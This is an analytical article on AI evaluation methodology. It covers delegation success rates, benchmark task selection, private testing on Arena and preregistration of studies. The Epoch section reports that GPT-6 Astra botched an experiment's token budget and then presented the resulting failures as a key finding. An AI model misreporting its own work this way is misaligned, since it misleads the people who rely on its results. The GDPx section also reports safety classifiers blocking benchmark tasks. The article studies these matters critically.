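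On tasks of two to four hours, agents went from 0.30 successes per failure in March to 0.85 in October. If the agents had not improved and the whole rise came from changes in delegation, researchers would have had to become nearly three times as good at picking tasks that would succeed over tasks that would fail. For the longer tasks, the factor is 3.6.

Another rough check is whether a change in the mix of work could explain the 23-point rise. Suppose that, for tasks of two to four hours, the success rate had been 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code all year. Moving a tenth of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would then raise the overall rate by 5.4 points, so a 23-point rise would require moving 43% of all tasks. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely. Researchers could also have become better at choosing tasks within each kind of work, or at writing requests,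 and this calculation doesn't account for either. Even so, models improved so much in 2026 that their improvement very likely explains some of the rise.

### How the delegated work has changed

In its September edition, OpenAI tracked the mix of work by sorting agents' output, measured in tokens (small pieces of text), into categories of AI research. Epoch AI had modelled this classification on O*NET, and it runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring also grew notably. Agents later did very well at monitoring, so its growth could have raised the average, although token counts are a poor guide to the number of tasks.

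Colleagues used to provide some of the technical help. Posts to one of the main internal help channels fell, as did attendance at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments. One team stopped holding its sessions. People presumably now take the questions they once brought to these sessions to agents, and those questions can then count as delegated tasks.

High-level planning remained a minimal share of agents' output, so the success rates contain almost no evidence on whether agents could plan research, and reweighting can't supply it. Interviews are more informative. According to The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said agents had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

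The mix of tasks also changed because of events unrelated to the agents' ability, which shifted the problems researchers were working on. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused part of its training work and restricted its research systems. The number of workweeks OpenAI counted as contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, which it attributes to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the incident.

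Delegation is also changing outside OpenAI's research teams. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) studies records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people outside the original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

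That last figure partly reflects how much people use the tool. If one request in a hundred is that long, a user who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one, and a user who makes 100 has a 63% chance. So the share of users could rise sixfold with no change in the mix of requests. A tenfold rise probably includes a shift towards longer tasks, but the share of *requests* over eight hours would measure that shift more directly.

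### Separating better models from different requests

The simplest correction is to hold the mix fixed. If *w*ₖ is the share of tasks of kind *k* in a reference month and *p*ₖ is the agent's success rate on that kind in a later month, the adjusted rate is

Σ*w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

With the starting mix of half easy and half hard tasks, the better agent in the example scores 65% instead of 50%, and the unchanged agent scores 50% instead of 70%. OpenAI could publish its results this way, with success rates by kind and length of task and the number of tasks in each group. The method assumes that the difficulty of the tasks within each group doesn't change over time. If researchers become choosier about which inference code to delegate, the adjusted rate rises even if the agent hasn't improved.

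Randomly assigning models removes that assumption. OpenAI could send a random half of one month's requests to an older model without telling the researchers which model they had. Both models would then get the same mix of delegated work. Suppose the March model completed 23% of requests in March and 35% in October, while the new model completed 46% in October. Of the 23-point rise, 11 points would come from the better model and 12 from changes in the requests, including researchers' greater skill in writing them. Rerunning saved requests on both models would give a similar comparison without slowing anyone down, but testers would need copies of the code and files as they were at the time of each request.

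Neither method covers the work that people keep for themselves. To include it, researchers would have to list their tasks before deciding which to delegate, then give an agent a random sample of the tasks they withheld. Suppose they list 4,000 tasks and delegate 2,000, of which the agent completes 1,200. They then sample 200 of the other 2,000, and the agent completes 40. Each sampled task represents ten withheld tasks, so the agent would complete an estimated 400 of the withheld tasks. That makes 1,600 of all 4,000, or 40%, compared with 60% for the delegated tasks alone. The drawback is that the researchers must write up and check 200 tasks they expected would be a waste of time to delegate.

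METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because participants chose neither the task nor the model, changes in what people delegate can't explain the difference. But making one script run faster is a very small, clearly defined part of AI research with an obvious measure of success. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the newer model helps more on this task, but very weak evidence of how much more it helps on average across a researcher's week.

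### Anthropic's count of work that Claude leads

Anthropic uses records of its own research to estimate the share of all its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights each task by human working time, so a day's work counts for more than a quick question. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

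The larger denominator makes the figure less sensitive to people's choice of what to delegate. Suppose the team in the example has 400 tasks every month, whether or not it delegates them. At the start, the agent completes 50 of them, or 12.5%. When the researchers stop delegating hard tasks, this share falls to 10.5%, even though the success rate on delegated tasks rises to 70%. With the better agent, the share rises to 31%, even though the success rate on delegated tasks is the same as at the start.

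An agent's share of all work still depends on both its ability and people's willingness to delegate. The share fell in the second month even though the agent stayed the same, and in a real company it could rise just because managers told everyone to use the tool. Anthropic's 26% is also not a success rate, because Claude can lead a task and still produce a poor result. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The gap between this 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

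Better models probably explain at least part of the rise at Anthropic. In a separate assessment, METR found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Benchmark scores don't depend on what Anthropic's staff choose to delegate, but they may overstate progress on research with less clear goals.

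### Epoch AI's tasks from its own staff

For its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI's staff chose 11 tasks from their regular duties, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, rather than from the work they give to AI. They judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading checklist. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

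A model can meet an average of 65% of checklist items and still produce no acceptable work, because acceptance requires nearly every item to be right. If a task had ten items and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per item, it would do so 60% of the time. Real checklist items are not independent, and some are much harder than others, but the arithmetic shows how acceptance could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. Hong and colleagues expect a similar pattern.

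Eleven tasks are too few for a precise rate. If they were a random sample of Epoch's work, finding none acceptable would still be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 24%. If a model's task scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval around its 65% average would run from about 52% to 78%. The tasks are not a random sample and come from one small research organisation, so these intervals leave out the error from the choice of tasks.

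Epoch also removed the task of making a basic chart because AI had learned to do it. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task is reasonable if the aim is to track what remains for humans, but it is still failure hunting. If the chart task were restored with full marks, the average would be about 68%, and AI would meet the employee standard on one task instead of none. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI masters, its reports could continue to show no acceptable work even as AI comes to do most of the job.

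A sample this small is more useful for learning why work fails, since the staff can examine each result closely. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the experiment had run and the write-up had a conclusion, an automated classifier looking for signs of completion could easily have counted the work as a success.

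## GDPx: the case for testing only the hardest valuable work

Epoch AI dropped its chart-making task once models could do it, because it wanted to track the work that remained for humans. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, built a benchmark on similar reasoning. GDPx, released in November 2026, covers 11 fields where the firm expects advanced AI to be most valuable. Its tasks are so hard that the best model at launch scored 12%.

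### The argument against weighting by GDP

Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from a few fields where the most capable models earn back their high cost. An estate agent who wants a routine lease summarised can use a cheap model and gains little from a better one, but a chip designer might pay a great deal for a model that finds one more error before manufacturing starts. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) adds that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. If so, much of a test like GDPval, whose tasks Patwardhan and colleagues drew from 44 occupations in nine sectors, covers work where the newest models make no difference.

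This argument changes the target population from paid work in general to work where a better model is worth paying for. That choice is legitimate and useful for investors and AI companies.

SemiAnalysis also argues that a task every leading model passes can't show which model is better. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make the same point with numbers, although they oppose choosing tasks because models fail them. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%, but they estimate that detecting the second improvement takes two orders of magnitude more tasks. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about twelve times as many, which is still prohibitive when each task takes an expert days to write.

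GDPx separates some models well. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0% and the much cheaper DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 5.4%, so Opus had about 2.4 times the odds of success. On Agents' Last Exam, a broader test, the same models scored 43.4% and 36.1%, an odds ratio of only 1.4. The tests cover different fields, so difficulty may not be the only reason the gap was larger on GDPx.

But tasks can also be too hard to separate models efficiently. Suppose one model has 1.5 times another's odds of success. They might score 60% and 50% on medium tasks, and 17% and 12% on hard ones. Detecting the difference would take about twice as many hard tasks as medium ones. Kan and colleagues describe making tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Tasks that models solve about half the time would distinguish today's models better, though a test on which models first score 12% will stay useful for longer.

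The revenue argument is also a better reason to choose valuable fields than to choose the hardest tasks within them. A bank's routine analysis brings in revenue too, and the bank can profit from an AI that handles it reliably.

### 206 tasks from 14 partners

The fields are chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

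The overall score weights the 11 fields equally, which fits poorly with the argument for choosing them. If revenue will be concentrated, some of the 11 will bring in far more than others. Suppose software engineering accounted for half the revenue, and a model scored 20% there and 10% in every other field. It would score 10.9% overall with equal weights and 15% with revenue weights.

SemiAnalysis commissioned the 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies, three for chip design, two for materials science and one for each of the other nine fields. According to the November follow-up, the aim was to make the tasks "truly representative of their respective domains". But tasks that leading models rarely solve are not a representative sample of a field in which those models solve many tasks. Specialists can still make a task realistic, and Kan and colleagues rightly stress that it takes expertise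 to make one hard for the right reasons.

The choice of partners also affects the capability profile. In most fields one company wrote every task, so a low score could mean either that AI is weak in the field or that this company writes harder tasks than the others.

Suppose a law partner drafts 100 tasks, a leading model solves 80, and the partner keeps only the 20 it failed. A chip design partner drafts 25 tasks, the model solves 8, and the partner drops 5 of those 8. On the resulting sets of 20 tasks, the model scores 0% in law and 15% in chip design, although it solved 80% of the law drafts and 32% of the chip design drafts. Readers could correct for this distortion if partners published how many drafts they discarded and how models had done on them.

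SemiAnalysis and its partners have commercial interests in the results. SemiAnalysis sells subscribers a "Tokenomics model" about the economics of AI, so its forecast of where AI revenue will come from overlaps with a product it sells. Kan and colleagues credit better benchmarks to startups that build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for training models. Startups that sell these tasks benefit from showing that models fail at them. These interests don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to want outside checks of the tasks and grading.

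### Zero in finance and law

Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, and GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and recursive self-improvement. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly zero. If Opus 5.5 scored zero in both, its overall score of 12.0% means it averaged 14.7% in the other nine fields.

These zeros can't be used to rank the models or to tell how close any of them came to passing. A model that makes one mistake in a long contract gets the same zero as one that never opens the file. The zeros are also imprecise. If the tasks were split evenly, each field would have about 19, and a model that passed none of them could still have a true success rate of up to 15% on tasks of that kind.

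Other tests of professional work give very different results. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 80 finance tasks that would take a professional 16.6 hours on average. An attempt passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which typically has more than 50. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page also lists results from the company's own finance and law tests.

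| Test | Work | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPx | Finance | 0% for nearly every model | |
| GDPx | Law | 0% for nearly every model | |
| DAYJOB | Finance | 23.9% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Finance | 25.1% | Grok 4.6 |
| SnorkelLegal | Law | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, corporate law, consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, so roughly the same model can look nearly competent at professional work or incapable of it, depending on the tasks and the grading. None of these tests is a probability sample of legal or financial work either, but together they show that GDPx's zeros don't mean AI can do almost nothing in these fields.

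### Refusals that count as failures

Some models scored lower because their safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous, stopped them from doing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues name Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as affected. They consider Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity, and suggest that Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology because its classifiers are weaker.

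A refusal is a failure to a customer choosing a product, but missing data to someone asking what the model could do with its safeguards removed. SemiAnalysis also published a ranking without the three fields, which removes most of the problem but excludes every cybersecurity and biology task that the models did attempt. Reporting refusals separately in each field would serve both kinds of reader.

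### Agents' Last Exam: broad coverage with a very hard tier

Kan and colleagues also criticise *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, for basing its choice of fields on O*NET. Sun, Han and colleagues started from the 1,016 entries in O*NET and had a small language model screen them for work that people do on a computer. After merging variants of the same occupation, they grouped the resulting 117 occupation codes into 51 subfields, then added four for newer kinds of work, making 55.

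More than 250 experts then helped supply tasks, mostly by uploading projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each task had to match real professional practice, which the paper calls representativeness. It also had to be complex and have a result that a program could check. Applying a colour filter to a video was not complex enough. "Design an RPG game with monsters" was unsuitable because it had no checkable target, but reproducing an existing game was acceptable. The collection therefore covers many fields but leaves out the short jobs and much of the open-ended work in each. It had 1,490 tasks in the June paper, about 150 of them public.

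Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three overlapping tiers. Near-Term has work that current agents can partly complete. Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks to cover every subfield. Last-Exam has the hardest tasks, described as those on which most agents score zero. The table shows their latest results by tier, for models from the first half of 2026. The last column includes credit for partly correct work.

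| Agent and model | Near-Term, 67 tasks | Full-Spectrum, 55 tasks | Last-Exam, 38 tasks | Last-Exam with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

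The 2.6% is one task out of 38. Partial credit makes the hardest tier much more informative because it separates GPT-5.5 from Fable 5 even though neither passed a task. It would also help distinguish models on GDPx's finance and law tasks.

If the team assigned tasks to the Last-Exam tier because agents had failed them, the near-zero pass rates result from that selection and are weak evidence about AI's abilities. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that Codex with GPT-5.5 had passed 8.6% of the hardest tier. The revised paper gives 0.0% for the same agent and model. Repeated runs or corrected grading could explain the change, but so could moving the tasks the agent had passed to another tier.

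The newest results, for version 1.1 with 122 public tasks, have no breakdown by tier. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. These scores aren't comparable with the June ones. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page for the first version lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. GPT-6 Astra scores 42.6% on version 1.1, so Opus 5.5's lead over it shrank from 4 points to 0.8 when the tasks changed.

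### Older evidence on choosing tasks by model failure

In 2021, researchers in language understanding faced a similar problem, as models had overtaken the human scores on their standard tests. Many responded with adversarial filtering, which collects the examples that a chosen "filter" model fails. Bowman and Dahl argued that this is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Such a test can lose whole skills that a task requires because the filter model already has them. It also rewards developers for making a new model's errors different from the filter model's, even if the new model makes just as many.

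Bowman and Dahl asked for benchmarks that are much harder, much larger or both, with reliable answers, and that test the full range of skills. They did not think natural samples were always the solution, since a natural sample of text may mostly test factual knowledge when the researcher wants to study language understanding.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effects of filtering on four datasets, using each of 18 language models as a filter. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process. Then they scored fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

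Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model ranked lower when it was used as the filter, typically by several places, and none ranked higher.

The filters also kept an unusually large share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Comparisons between models therefore depended heavily on the questions with the most doubtful answers. Phang and colleagues caution that some of these questions may be difficult rather than mislabelled. They also expected some changes in rank, because a few questions can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%.

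OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models had failed supports the finding about doubtful questions, since most of the audited tasks were seriously flawed. A test builder who keeps the tasks that models fail will collect broken tasks along with hard ones unless someone checks every task. GDPx's specialist partners may do this well, but their checks need an independent audit.

The evidence on penalising the filter model is older and harder to apply to today's agents. Phang and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on short questions, so the penalty now could be larger or smaller. If GDPx's partners adjusted their tasks using Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, those models' scores may be too low relative to the others. Opus 5.5 led at launch despite any such penalty. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. It is probably a better model,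 but it may also have benefited from being released after the tasks were written.

### Leading at the limit and doing ordinary work

GDPx is best suited to showing whether new models can do valuable work that earlier ones could not. It can also give a rough idea of which model leads on such work. At launch, Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 1.1 percentage points, or about two of the 206 tasks. If each task counts as one random draw, the 95% interval around Opus 5.5's score of 12.0% runs from about 8% to 17%, which includes the scores of the next five models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests because all the models faced the same tasks, but a two-task lead is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

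A test of only the hardest valuable work can't estimate how much ordinary work AI can do. PYMNTS treated Agents' Last Exam as such an estimate when it reported that the best agent completed 26.2% of 1,490 real assignments. The result came from the public tasks, roughly a tenth of the collection, and even the full collection excludes short jobs. Adding short jobs could raise the score without any change in the agent.

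Success on hard tasks also doesn't guarantee reliability on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but got all four prompts in a related group right only 85.8% of the time on average. Much of that drop is expected, since a 97% chance of success on each of four independent prompts gives an 89% chance of getting all four right, but it still matters to anyone who delegates many small jobs.

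Kelly and colleagues' prompts aren't a fair sample of easy work either. They selected them partly for "Shock Value", meaning that a frontier model's failure would be surprising. Averaging their results with GDPx's wouldn't give a balanced profile, because both sets leave out most of the work in between and neither shows how common its tasks are.

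## Fixing the tasks and the analysis in advance

A tester who has drawn a fair sample of tasks can still choose which results to report. Suppose a bank picks 300 help-desk chats at random and its AI assistant resolves 210 of them, or 70%. If the bank drops 20 chats in which the assistant ran out of time, the rate becomes 75%. Counting the best of three attempts at each chat would raise it further. The bank could also try several prompts, leave out a weak category, or test several assistants and report only the best one. Some of these choices are defensible, but making them after seeing the results is showcase selection.

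The choice of measure alone can change the conclusion. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will re-share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will reach ten re-shares can be right almost 100% of the time, mostly because few posts do. With the same data, predictions of the exact number of re-shares explain only about 35% of the variation.

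*Preregistration* means publishing the tasks, measures and analysis plan before anyone knows the results. Websites such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework store the plan with a time stamp. A plan for the bank's test might look like this:

| What to fix | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Population and frame | All questions to the help desk in one year; the log of 30,000 written chats |
| Sampling rule | A lottery for 300 chats, using a public random number from a stated future date |
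| Model version | The exact version, and what to do if the provider withdraws it |
| Tools and budget | Read access to account records; five minutes and $1 per chat |
| Attempts | One per chat |
| Grading | Two staff members who don't know which model replied; a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | Only chats with missing text; running out of time counts as a failure |
| Stopping rule | Stop after all 300 chats, whatever the score so far |
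| Main analysis | Share of chats resolved, with a 95% interval; results by type of question are secondary |

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a company has ten variants of a model, each of which would solve 60% of the tasks in the population. It tests each variant on a separate random sample of 600 tasks, so each score has a standard error of 2 points, and it publishes only the highest score. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the company can expect to publish about 63%, with the extra 3 points due entirely to chance.

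| Variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

The usual 95% interval around the best of ten scores would contain the true success rate of 60% only 78% of the time. If a competitor tested a single model once, and that model truly solved 62% of tasks, it would score below the published result about two times in three.

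In practice, a company would probably give all ten variants the same tasks. An unusually easy sample would then raise every score together, without helping one variant beat another. If this gave the scores a correlation of 0.5, the inflation from choosing the best variant would fall to about 2.2 points.

Real variants also differ in quality, so it is sensible to test several and release the best. If their true success rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent scores would be about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead would reflect better quality. The company could remove the other half by testing the winner on a fresh sample of tasks and publishing only the second score. Publishing all ten scores would at least let readers correct for the selection themselves.

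### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing several unreleased models there under anonymous labels and publishing the rating of only one. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

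According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 variants then published a model that took second place. Arena's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of model variants and found that testing 20 of them raised the best rating by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from testing 10. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

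In its reply, Arena called the simulation's assumptions arbitrary and estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, but a company can still benefit from a random difference by publishing the higher rating. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and the highest rating among 27 copies should be about 21 points too high.

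Arena's 11-point estimate covers only inflation from luck, while the simulation's estimate also includes the benefit of choosing among models that really differ. On the usual rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of comparisons, and one with a 50-point lead wins about 57%.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy, published in March 2024, allowed any provider to test variants, subject to capacity. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the dispute.

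Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that was tested anonymously has a "preliminary" rating until it receives enough votes after release. A company that wants a rating published just before release must confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one tested. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired. But companies may still test several private variants, see the results privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

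New votes reduce the inflation only gradually if the old votes still count. If a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would halve the error, and a further 27,000 would reduce it to about 1 point. Calculating the published rating from post-release votes alone would remove this inflation at once.

### A registered trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

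Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted (number 235922) before participants began. They registered the full statistical plan (number 249463) after the trial started, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks.

| Analysis | Status | With AI | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Main outcome, registered | 5.2% | 6.6% | *P* = 0.759 |
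| Cell culture, all participants | Secondary, in the plan | 68.8% | 55.3% | *P* = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | Supporting, in the plan | 79.7% | 62.5% | *P* = 0.025 |
| All five tasks combined in one model | Chosen after the results | | | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result provides no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without, and the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only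 about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The cell culture results suggest that AI may help with that task. Hong and colleagues planned four secondary comparisons, one per task, and did not correct for multiple comparisons because each task measures a different skill. That is reasonable if readers consider each task separately, but four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The result for regular attenders needs more caution because it excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. If AI affected who kept attending, randomization no longer ensures that the remaining groups are comparable.

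The combined analysis is exploratory. It uses more of the data than the main outcome does and can sensibly be read as showing a modest benefit, but its interval also includes zero benefit. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These 22 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones.

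Without a registered main outcome, a team could have led with the comparison of 79.7% and 62.5% and reported that AI significantly improves laboratory skills. The researchers still published that comparison, but registration lets readers see that it was one of several and not the one the trial was designed around.

### Preregistration in AI research

Preregistration was rare in language research when van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned it. They proposed lists of questions for different kinds of study. Before analysing a system's errors, for example, researchers would write down how they plan to choose the outputs to examine, which makes it harder to pick convenient examples later. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommended *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews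 the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, which removes a reason to hide disappointing scores.

Hofman and colleagues split registration into two stages. Researchers describe the problem, data and measures before training a model, then register the finished model before running it on the test data. When six doctoral students tried the procedure, several needed reminders to commit to one option. Three described going back to the test data to improve the model when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, which would make the next score too high. The study is tiny, but it suggests that registration won't help much if researchers don't understand why they should use the test data only once.

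In some 2026 evaluations, researchers registered the tasks along with the analysis. *EnvOS* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, froze the task instances, budgets, exclusions, stopping rules and statistical analysis before the first run. The researchers could replace a run, up to a fixed limit, if the model's provider failed to deliver a response, but a run in which the agent used up its action budget counted as a failure. The bank would need a similar rule to keep it from discarding chats in which its assistant ran out of time. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers an earlier step, whether developers registered their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks before they built the test.

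Registering a set of tasks doesn't make it representative. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) registered a study that used the first 100 entries from each of two datasets. Registration stopped them from swapping entries later, but taking the first 100 was still convenience sampling.

### When the models change during the study

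One objection is that AI changes too fast for a fixed plan. A co-author of the biology trial writes for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to two new models, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the leading models of that summer, not of any one model.

Researchers can change their plans if they date and explain each amendment. Timing matters most, because researchers can't tailor an amendment to results they haven't seen. Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task after the laboratory work had ended, and replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they knew which group had done better. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed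 Open Model*, registered an evaluation and amended it 15 hours later, before the released model had made any predictions on the test data.

Too many amendments make a registration hard to check. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of model rankings, logged 147 amendments. Logging amendments is better than making them silently, but few readers will work through 147 entries to find the ones that affected the result.

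Thomas and colleagues instead use the steady supply of new models. A researcher registers the whole experiment, along with a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the experiment on the first eligible model released. Nobody can tune the prompts to that model beforehand because it doesn't exist yet at registration. The median wait for an eligible model would have been about 10 days.

The study tested the idea on two tasks where any effect would be false, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings on a series of models. A combination that produced a false effect on one model usually did not produce it on the next. The false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on a task about spotting AI-written peer reviews, and in 32 of 44 on a task about comparing diets. In the preregistered part of the study, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

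Much of this protection comes from retesting, because chance results usually don't recur, as when a company retests the best of ten models. On the diet task, about a quarter of all valid results showed a false effect. If the two models' results were unrelated, about three quarters of the false effects would therefore vanish on the next model, which is close to what happened. On the peer review task, about 12% of results showed a false effect, but 26% of the false effects recurred, so some settings carried a bias from one model to the next, which registration for the next model can't remove.

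### Exploration and private tasks

Another objection is that researchers often learn most from patterns they did not expect. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say that their own most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time". Researchers who preregister can still report such patterns if they label them as exploratory, as Li does for every unregistered analysis. They can then test the patterns on new tasks. If the bank notices that its assistant does badly on questions about mortgages, it can report this as an exploratory finding and register a second sample of mortgage chats to check it.

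Publishing the tasks in advance also risks models training on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite a study in which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on new school mathematics problems than on the well-known public test the problems were written to match. They propose a sealed exam in which the organisers publish the rules, then competitors commit to a model version before anyone runs the tasks. The tasks become public afterwards.

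To show that they haven't changed the tasks in the meantime, the organisers publish a *hash* of the encrypted file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same code. A hash doesn't show that the tasks stayed secret. A company that runs them on its own servers could keep a copy, so a sealed set is safest when used for a single round.

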